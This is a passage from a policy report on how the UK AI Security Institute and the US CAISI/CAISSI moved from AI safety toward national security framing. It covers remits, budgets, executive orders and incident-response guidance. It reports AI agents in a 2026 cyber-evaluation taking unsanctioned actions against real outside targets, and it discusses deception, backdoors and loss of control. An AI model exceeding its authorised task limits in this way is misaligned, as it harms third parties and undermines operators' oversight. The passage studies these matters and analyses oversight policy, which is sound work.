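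The government published only an abridged version of the assessment by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which advises ministers, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *New Environmental Intelligence Assessment Points to Catastrophic Security Risks*. Officials had planned to release it in October 2025 but reportedly held it back because its conclusions were "too negative". The Oxford Scientist's *Biodiversity loss poses national security threat, new government report finds* reports that it came out on 20 January only after Ruth Chambers of the think tank Green Alliance made a freedom of information request. *We Need to Talk About Ecosystem Collapse*, from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the reported delay to the prime minister's office.

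Members of Parliament scheduled a debate on the shortened version for 3 September, according to the House of Commons Library's *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security* (2026).

Australia has been more secretive. Its Office of National Intelligence gave ministers an assessment of climate-related security threats in late 2022. Foreign Minister Penny Wong said it would stay secret, and the government refused to release even a redacted version, according to SBS's *Labor won't release climate report on national security threat*. In the Parliament of Australia's *Climate Risk Assessment*, a Senate committee later recommended that a declassified version be released within three months.

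The government did make a small part of the work public. According to The Conversation's *Extreme weather leaves energy networks vulnerable to hostile actors, climate statement warns*, an annual climate statement used a declassified "snapshot" of the work and warned that energy networks strained by extreme weather would be easier for "hostile actors" to sabotage. The warning may well be right, but it makes a heatwave sound dangerous mainly because saboteurs could exploit it.

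Australia published a separate civilian assessment of climate risks in September 2025, so the public has some official account of the danger. But it still cannot see the intelligence agency's view of how warming could affect other countries and Australia's own defence. Chris Barrie, a former head of the Australian armed forces, wants the report released. He told Oberon Review that keeping it secret "does not reduce the risk" and only delays preparation.

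### The critics' case and the defenders' reply

Critics of the military argument worry that if officials describe future drought victims mainly as migrants who might destabilise other countries, a government could spend money on border guards instead of irrigation or cutting emissions. The 2026 American assessment gives some support to this concern, since it mentions extreme weather only as a cause of migration.

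Defenders can reply that soldiers will have to deal with floods and failed states whatever anyone calls them, and that an analyst can predict a drought without recommending a border fence. They also argue that governments need people who look further ahead than next year. Sikorsky and two colleagues wrote in Foreign Policy that destroying the capacity to analyse long-term trends, including climate change and artificial intelligence, would put American security at risk. The officers of 2007 helped give climate a place in military planning, but nobody can say how much this added to public support for cutting emissions.

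The objection about secrecy is harder to answer. Intelligence agencies have good reasons to protect sources and avoid insulting allies whose governments they expect to fail. But the British delay reportedly had more to do with an unwelcome message than with protecting secrets. Defenders can point out that governments are free to publish their assessments. The United States published a national intelligence estimate on climate change in October 2021 (Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2023), and Germany released its own assessment in 2024.

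Critics object that the energy security argument can justify fossil fuels as easily as renewables. American policy since 2025 and the return to coal in 2026 support this objection. Defenders can answer that Europe built far more renewable capacity after 2022 and that its coal use soon fell again. But renewables were also becoming cheaper and the EU already had binding climate laws, so security concerns don't fully explain these changes.

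Some defenders accept the objection and try to set limits. *Lessons on Energy Security after the Hormuz Crisis*, by the Energy Transitions Commission, a group that promotes the shift to clean energy, distinguishes a temporary increase in burning coal from building new coal capacity and warns against building too many LNG terminals. An energy minister could use that distinction to keep an old coal plant open through a shortage. But to justify closing the plant afterwards, while it still runs reliably on domestic coal, the minister would need to mention greenhouse gas emissions, or at least air pollution.

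## The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The press release focused on weapons and crime and did not mention the risk of losing control of AI. The institute kept working on that risk, and in November 2026 the prime minister quoted its warning about it to Parliament. The new name did not guarantee that this work would continue. American intelligence agencies had treated climate change as a security issue for years before leaving it out of their annual threat assessment in March 2025.

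### The remit of November 2023

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit. The UK government promised in its press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, to explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely", which it called unlikely but extreme.

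The fuller plan, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists four priorities for early tests of AI models:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime, spread disinformation or acquire weapons.
- **Societal impacts:** bias, discrimination, manipulation and harm to privacy or democracy.
- **Safety and security of the system:** how easily someone could get round a model's safeguards.
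- **Loss of control:** whether people might become unable to restrain a system.

The institute would study loss of control by testing whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene. It might also track whether AI systems could help build more powerful ones, and it would house the secretariat of an international report on AI risks. The institute would not regulate companies, certify any model as safe or decide which models companies could release.

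The department put both safety and security within the institute's remit. It defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. AI security meant protecting AI systems from attack, for example by stopping a thief from stealing a model. Under those definitions, a terrorist's use of a chatbot to make a poison is a safety problem, but the ministers who chose the new name in 2025 called it a security problem.

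The national security work also predated 2025. Dual-use capabilities came first on the 2023 list, and the department planned to draw on defence and intelligence experts because some tests require very sensitive knowledge.

### What the government added and dropped

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", and gave chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples.

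The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess the risks of the most advanced models.

The government said the institute, which tests AI models before their release, would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Of these, only bias had been among the 2023 priorities. Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) said other parts of his department were dealing with bias, including through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems.

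### What Kyle said about loss of control

| Risk | Plan, November 2023 | Press release, 14 February 2025 | Speech, 14 February | Letter and written statement, 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Cyber-attacks | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not listed | Included | Included | Included |
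| Bias | Included | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Loss of control | Included | Not mentioned | "Catastrophic" | Risks "from the models themselves" |

Anyone who read only the press release could have concluded that the government had dropped loss of control as a concern. In *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, Jackson (2025) called the change a significant departure from the institute's original mandate. Her list of its new priorities covered weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, as the press release did.

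Kyle was much clearer in Munich. According to *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI "could undermine human control". He added that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs".

His letter to Onwurah was milder. Citing the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, he wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from their misuse, and that the government could not ignore this. He made the same point in his written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), adding that the institute "will be critical to this mission". Both documents clearly include loss of control in the institute's work, though neither uses that phrase.

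Loss of control was still named as a risk, though less prominently than in 2023. Kyle gave his strongest warning about it to defence and foreign policy officials, which suggests that he saw no conflict between that risk and treating AI as a security issue. This is some evidence against the expectation, drawn from Ole Wæver's work, that people who think about security in terms of enemies will have trouble with a danger that involves no enemy.

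On the government's website, the AI Security Institute says its mission is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced ...". This description mentions neither bioweapons nor loss of control, so it is too general to settle the matter.

### Security as a route to growth

The press release linked security to economic growth. It said the institute would make AI safer, which would give the public more confidence in it. People and businesses would then use AI more, the economy would grow, and there would be "more money in people's pockets". On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to look for uses of AI in public services and scientific research.

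Sunak's government had made a similar argument in 2023, when it said that safer AI would make wider adoption possible. But Kyle put more emphasis on growth. In Munich, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and assured companies that testing was not a barrier to market access or innovation.

This argument could put pressure on the institute, because if its job is to build confidence in AI, a frightening test result looks like a failure even when the test was good.

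A reorganisation in July 2026 brought the institute closer to the officials who promote AI. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that month, broke up the technology department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which also took charge of AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government would drive the overall strategy and "unlock the opportunities" for growth. The move could make it easier for the institute to warn the prime minister, but also easier for officials with other priorities to put pressure on it. The results it has published since then are some evidence that it can still report bad news.

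### Staff, money and research

In June 2026, the AI Security Institute reported having more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. According to an estimate in the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), that is about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. The institute also had priority access to publicly funded supercomputers.

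The institute gave seven examples of its research areas. Three of them concern misalignment and loss of control:

- **Alignment:** how reliably AI systems behave as intended, and how to improve this.
- **Control:** how to oversee systems that may be somewhat misaligned.
- **Autonomy:** whether systems can do AI research on their own, copy themselves, manipulate people or otherwise evade control.

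The other four examples are cyber misuse, safeguards, AI's influence on people's views, and how society can cope with widespread use of AI. Some of the old work on societal impacts therefore continued after the decision to drop bias. Chemical weapons and crime, which ministers had stressed in 2025, aren't among the examples. The institute may well be working on both, since the list is incomplete and some of that work is probably secret. But the list is evidence against the idea that the renaming had displaced research on loss of control.

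The institute also reported more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The £66 million total does not show how much goes to alignment. An institute could list three alignment research areas and still spend most of its money on cyber tests.

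The pessimistic view of reframing is that the work shifts slowly, as new staff replace those who remember the original purpose. In June 2026, the institute's interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, a background that fits the focus on security. But Ian Hogarth, the chair since 2023, was still there, and the chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. So the institute has not yet had the staff turnover that would properly test the pessimistic view.

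### Tests of AI agents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the institute found evidence of misalignment while testing how AI could be misused. The test measured how well AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, could solve a cybersecurity challenge. On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual activity. According to its *Incident Report*, some agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations.

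The institute reviewed all 122 runs of the challenge and found 19 such actions in 10 of them. It gave the number of runs for the two models involved, from which one can work out the rest:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

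About 8 percent of all runs and 21 percent of the Mythos 5 runs included at least one unsanctioned action. These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would behave this way again, because the 19 actions in the table weren't independent. Most came from one agent's sustained activity, and some runs influenced others.

The institute had also made such behaviour more likely. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the companies' filters against cyber misuse, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude it could not solve the challenge within the permitted limits. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed. The institute could not say whether the agents understood that they were affecting the real world. It found no evidence of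 real-world harm, though in several cases avoiding harm depended on people being alert.

Nobody had asked the agents to act against outsiders, so this was misalignment in the sense used here, but it was not loss of control, because the institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* described the results as evidence of a growing control problem. The institute concluded that harm may come from capable agents exceeding their authority as well as from people misusing AI, which is close to what Kyle told Onwurah in 2025.

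People who think security work will cover misalignment can point to this episode, since a test of hacking skills revealed behaviour that nobody intended. But the institute had not designed the test to look for such behaviour, and a general security alarm detected it after it had begun. The institute then started checking past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, and promised to monitor future tests as they run and to limit the agents' internet access.

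In its August report, the AI Security Institute acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and had been too slow to reconsider as models became more capable. It now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and to limit in advance what it could do. The institute also plans to have METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, take part in an independent review of the incident.

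### What the public and Parliament can see

The August report embarrassed the companies and the institute. Publishing it is good evidence that the institute still reports on the original risk. The institute also publishes a *Frontier AI Trends Report* on how AI capabilities are changing.

The institute publishes only some of its findings, and outsiders can't know what it has left out. In Munich, Kyle said he had told the institute to test models from every country, but that the government could not discuss these results publicly and would share them with allies. Even so, the institute reports on its home page that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download, match the cyber skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

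Members of Parliament have also had trouble getting access to the institute. In a September 2026 letter to its director, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The reorganisation and the investigation of the agents may explain the delay. But the institute needs Parliament to question it because it has no independent board or regulator's powers.

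### Testing by permission

The institute can test unreleased models only if companies let it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to demand access, and that Parliament would have to pass a law to change this.

The weakness became obvious in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Politico then reported that the White House had asked leading companies to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the companies restored access after 17 days.

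Neither name would have prevented this. Presenting AI as a matter of national security may even make cooperation between governments harder, because it gives another country a reason to keep its companies' most advanced models to itself. However, the White House might have made the same request of an AI Safety Institute.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on early access and do more to support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check whether AI systems work safely. They cite a government estimate that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They admit that this would exceed the institute's present remit and warn against overstretching its technical staff. The proposal could make testing cheaper and more common, but it would also give the institute an economic purpose that might compete with research on loss of control.

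### The warning of November 2026

On 29 November 2026, the institute's directors sent the prime minister a letter about the risks of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They thought, though they were far from sure, that AI could outpace people's ability to supervise and restrain it if development continued as it was. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as seeing "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

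The directors' main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. They thought this had come much closer in recent months. The 2023 plan had mentioned tracking AI's ability to create more powerful AI, so the letter continued work from the original remit. The letter also covered misalignment. According to a German news summary, HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, the directors wrote that no known method can fully ensure that models always act as their developers intend.

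Burnham quoted the warning to a parliamentary committee the next day and had the letter published. He said humans must always retain control over AI systems. In September, when a party leader asked him in the Commons about Anthropic withholding its model, he had acknowledged "risks to national security". By November, he was talking about the original risk of losing control of AI.

He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion. The institute's findings had therefore affected the government's agenda, which partly satisfies the check on use.

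They had not yet led to a binding rule. Burnham asked companies to be open about risks and offered to have the institute evaluate their models, but they could refuse. On 1 December, the institute published a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra solved its most advanced cyber challenge in a little over five hours. OpenAI had released the model two weeks earlier, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said the institute had tested an earlier version and that the public version had stricter safeguards.

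Burnham's speech also came days after an AI-assisted cyber-attack disrupted the ministry that pays benefits. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These attacks are misuse of AI, but they may have made politicians more willing to listen to a warning about losing control of it. It is impossible to tell how much the letter would have achieved in a quieter month.

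### Kyle's promise and AI Now's criticism

In the February 2025 press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". The evidence mostly supports him on loss of control, since the institute has continued to study the risk, publish findings and warn ministers about it. But the same press release excluded bias, which the government had made a priority in 2023, and announced a new team on crime.

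Kyle said in his written statement that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and Hogarth said the focus had been on security from the start. They may be right about how staff spent their time, but Kyle's statement is wrong about the remit, because the 2023 plan promised tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the social effects of AI, also criticised the change. In its statement, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, objected that the defence partnership was a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI, not that it had dropped loss of control. She feared that systems would be declared safe before they were ready, after superficial checks "under the banner of security", and she wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships.

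The institute's published tests don't fit the prediction that its approval would be superficial. It has reported serious faults in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it has always refused to certify any model as safe. But Khlaaf was mainly worried about defence, where much of the work is secret, so the public can't tell whether the institute's assessments for the military are equally strict.

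Her point about independence has held up better. The institute needs the companies' permission to test their unreleased models, and the government announced its agreement with Anthropic in the same press release as the new name. The institute still published the results on Mythos 5, so the relationship did not stop it from criticising Anthropic. But when access stopped for 17 days the following month, it had no legal way to insist on seeing the next model.

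## The US AI Safety Institute under three names

The Biden administration set up the American counterpart to Britain's institute in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under all three names, it has been a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards.

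The office's June 2025 remit did not mention loss of control. The subject returned in October 2026, when CAISSI and two security agencies published guidance on AI agents that act without instructions. By then, the White House had stopped the office from publishing its tests of AI models, and other officials were making the main decisions about the most powerful models.

### The 2023 order and the 2024 taskforce

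President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, defined the AI models that the government should worry about most. It called them "dual-use foundation models". These were large, general-purpose models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of how a model might do this:

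- by making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, which would enable powerful cyber-attacks
- by evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

The third example is close to loss of control, and the definition gave it the same status as weapons and hacking. The order required companies developing models that met the definition to tell the government about their training plans and safety test results.

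A year later, the institute's work already had a strong security focus. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) announced a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), chaired by the institute. Its other members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health. The group would test models for risks involving nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber-attacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. None of these subjects was about a system acting on its own, but the list ended with "and more", so it did not exclude loss of control.

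Trump's officials therefore inherited the security argument. The Biden administration had used it as an additional argument, alongside an order that still mentioned AI evading human control. The taskforce also outlasted the change of government, and by May 2026 it had members from more than 10 agencies.

The early institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. But the agreements did not require anyone to publish the results, and they did not cover other leading companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

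### The remit of June 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name on 3 June, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but promised that AI systems would remain secure by "our national security standards". He was therefore keeping the security argument while objecting to how the previous administration had used it.

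Under the new remit, set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI's evaluations will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Such as" leaves room for other risks, so whether the evaluations cover loss of control depends largely on whether that risk counts as demonstrable.

Misuse is fairly easy to demonstrate. A tester can ask a model how to make a nerve agent and have a chemist check the answer. Nobody can demonstrate a full loss of control without causing one, so testers have to look for smaller signs, such as a model that deceives its operator or disables a monitor. An official who wanted to keep loss of control on the agenda could point to these signs, though one who wanted to drop it could call it speculative. The case for keeping it would be much stronger after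 a real incident.

Much of the remit concerns foreign AI. CAISI was to compare American systems with those of "adversaries", follow international competition, and look for backdoors, which are hidden features that let someone secretly make a system misbehave. The search for backdoors is the closest the remit comes to misalignment, because it involves looking for covert behaviour, but the concern is behaviour that a foreign government might have planted. The same tests might catch an American model hiding something that nobody had planted, although the remit gives staff no particular reason to run them for that purpose.

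CAISI also had to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments and help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". It could still test models honestly, but reporting dangerous behaviour in an American model would make these duties harder to carry out. The same administration later declined to back the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

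At the time, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the office's primary role as "more or less the same". That was fair as a description of its tasks, since it would still write guidance, make voluntary agreements with companies and evaluate their models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that both companies had improved the security of their systems as a result of the office's joint research with the British institute. The companies were using its findings, but those findings were about security flaws.

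### Control and interpretability in the AI Action Plan

Seven weeks after the renaming, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which did discuss control. It acknowledged that experts poorly understand the inner workings of the most advanced systems and often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. It recommended a research programme on interpretability (working out what is happening inside a model), control, and robustness against attack. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would lead the programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

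The plan justified this research on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake, rather than on the risk that people might lose control of AI. This replacement frame supports work that people worried about misalignment also want, so they and military leaders would fund many of the same projects. The two groups might disagree later, if the systems became dependable enough for military use but researchers still could not tell what a more capable version would do.

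A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 followed the same approach. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directed the national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement covers the government's own tools and does not oblige anyone to assess whether a company could lose control of a model the government never buys.

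The Action Plan also directed NIST to remove references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from its framework for managing AI risks. Officials were willing to cut subjects they disliked, but they kept research on control. A less noticed passage called for adding AI failures to the government's existing emergency response plans, with NIST and CAISI in a leading role. That instruction mattered more in 2026 than the research programme did.

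### The risks in Executive Order 14409

By spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos and other models had become good enough at hacking to disrupt the administration's hands-off policy. Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order is about protecting computer systems from attack. The part on new models has three main steps.

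Officials first had to design a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, would then decide which models were above the threshold and call them "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer would choose together.

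The order doesn't mention biological weapons, chemical weapons or loss of control. As written, it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking, even if the model could help someone design a pathogen or regularly deceived its operators.

| Document | Cyber-attacks | Chemical and biological weapons | Human control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Named | Named | Named as a danger |
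| TRAINS taskforce, November 2024 | Named | Named | Not named |
| CAISI's remit, June 2025 | Named | Named | Not named |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Named | Named | Named as a research subject |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Named | Not named | Not named |

The order's section on crime directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into a computer. This covers a criminal who uses an AI system to break in, but it may not cover anyone if an agent breaks in during a test when nobody asked it to. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from outside attack.

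The order does not name CAISI either. It requires only that the agencies in charge consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST. CAISI's 2025 remit had put it in charge of "unclassified evaluations", so a classified process moved the most important test outside its role. Some secrecy is justified, because a published list of hacking tests would help developers train for them and might help attackers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out whether testers look at anything besides hacking.

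The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for developers. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, wrote in mid-October that the administration still had not made it public. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question mattered to Britain, whose institute had lost access to new models for 17 days. The framework may cover loss of control, but there is no public evidence that it does.

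Conner's title calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system, but the order says that nothing in its section on new models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Events later in June gave some reason to doubt how voluntary the arrangement was.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Eleven days after Trump signed the order, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that the government, citing national security, had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it would disable both models for all its customers.

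This was a remarkable use of power by an administration that opposed regulating AI, and it fits Ole Wæver's account of security as a claim to unusual powers. By citing security, the US administration got two leading models taken off the market within days. The British institute's statements about loss of control led to no binding rule in 2026.

CAISI had little say in this. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026), Chris Fall, who then led the office, was reportedly briefed on the technical capabilities of Anthropic's model. His staff seem to have tested it shortly before it went offline, but their evaluations seem to have had little influence. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, after a struggle between people close to the president that included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, Trump's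 former AI adviser. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Transformer reports that CAISI also had only a marginal role in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The fourth check is whether findings affect decisions. Here the government acted on a risk without relying much on the office it had set up to assess it. The president's advisers may have had the test results and weighed them against other things, which is their job. But no one published the results or the reasons, so the public can't tell whether the controls were too strict, too weak or lifted too early.

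Export controls are also a poor tool for addressing misalignment. They limit who can obtain a model, which makes sense if the danger is a foreign hacker, but they do much less about a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it. For example, OpenAI's agents were taking part in an OpenAI test when they attacked Hugging Face in July.

### Money and leadership

Press reports disagree about the office's budget because they count different things. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) gives $10 million a year, while Transformer gives about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million for the year. The office also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government fund for improving agencies' technology, which it is spreading over two years:

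funding this year = $10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million

The same choice explains why the Associated Press puts the British institute's budget at about eight times the American one and Transformer puts it at almost six times. When the loan runs out, the office will be back to $10 million unless Congress gives it more.

Transformer reports that the office has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and that its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. The office was still testing advanced models and doing research in July 2026. With an alignment researcher in such a senior job, it probably still considers misalignment. But nobody outside the office knows how much of the $15 million goes to that work, so outsiders can only partly check whether the risk is being studied.

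Its leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Some officials thought he was removed because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (2026). His replacement resigned after a few months. In November, the Associated Press found that the office still had no permanent head and that the head of NIST was its acting director.

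The trouble at CAISI came faster than the gradual drift that pessimists about reframing expect, and it had less to do with the office's name. Burns lost his job because of where he had worked. Calling the office the AI Safety Institute would not have protected it any better, because it had no law of its own and the commerce secretary decided its duties.

On 25 June, the House science committee approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to establish the office in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million, double the current appropriation but only a third more than the office has this year with the loan. An earlier draft of a larger bill had proposed $100 million. According to Transformer, committee members wanted to add more money, but a rule caps what they can authorise. If both houses don't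 pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

### The halt to public assessments

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. Hindustan Times attributed this to people familiar with the matter, who said testing and coordination with other agencies continued inside the government. White House officials had already told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

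People inside the administration disagreed about the reason. Some thought Cairncross wanted more influence over testing and were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group the work CAISI was already doing. Others, such as Sacks, worried that overzealous testing by anyone would slow companies down. OpenAI told officials that CAISI was important and should keep its powers. The office's new role had won it some support, though from the companies it tests rather than from voters. Those companies may simply prefer a familiar civilian tester to an unfamiliar intelligence agency.

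The halt was supposed to last while officials put the order into effect, and their deadline for the framework was 1 August. That month, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November, the Associated Press found that the reports had not resumed. NIST and CAISI published guidance and a workshop report in the autumn, but not test results for particular models, which are the most useful evidence on whether a model might misbehave. The British institute was meanwhile publishing such results for some of the same companies' systems.

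In October, the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to The Information, as relayed by the Singapore news channel CNA. A White House official said the move was necessary because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

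Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the office more influence and money. Both could happen. The June decisions showed that test results have little influence when the testers are far from the people deciding, and three officials in the White House might have more. But one of their new superiors would be the man who reportedly told the office to stop publishing.

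Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objected more broadly that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and executive discretion. He worried that it would overshadow consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His argument also applies to the risk of losing control of AI, because a few officials can easily set aside a risk that only they can read about.

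### The guidance of 16 October 2026

The best evidence that the office still works on misalignment is the guidance document *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. CAISSI wrote it with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, but in this guidance "super intelligence", or SI, means AI, and an "SI agent" is an AI agent. Trump had ordered agencies to use the new term in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* (2026) explains.

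The guidance introduces the term "SI control incident". According to the National Law Review, it means an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise explicit or implicit limits an operator has set to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. Those limits may be policies, controls or security measures. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

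Including implicit limits makes the definition much broader. An operator can't list everything an agent should leave alone. Under this definition, an agent that empties a bank account to pay for more computing power can't be excused just because nobody told it not to.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" told the agent to take it. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in something the agent reads, such as an email. It also excludes the actions of a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. In both cases, the guidance treats the agent as having followed instructions from the wrong person.

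Some invented cases show how the definition would probably apply:

| What happens | Who directed it | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator tells an agent to break into a rival's network, and it does | The operator | No, it is misuse |
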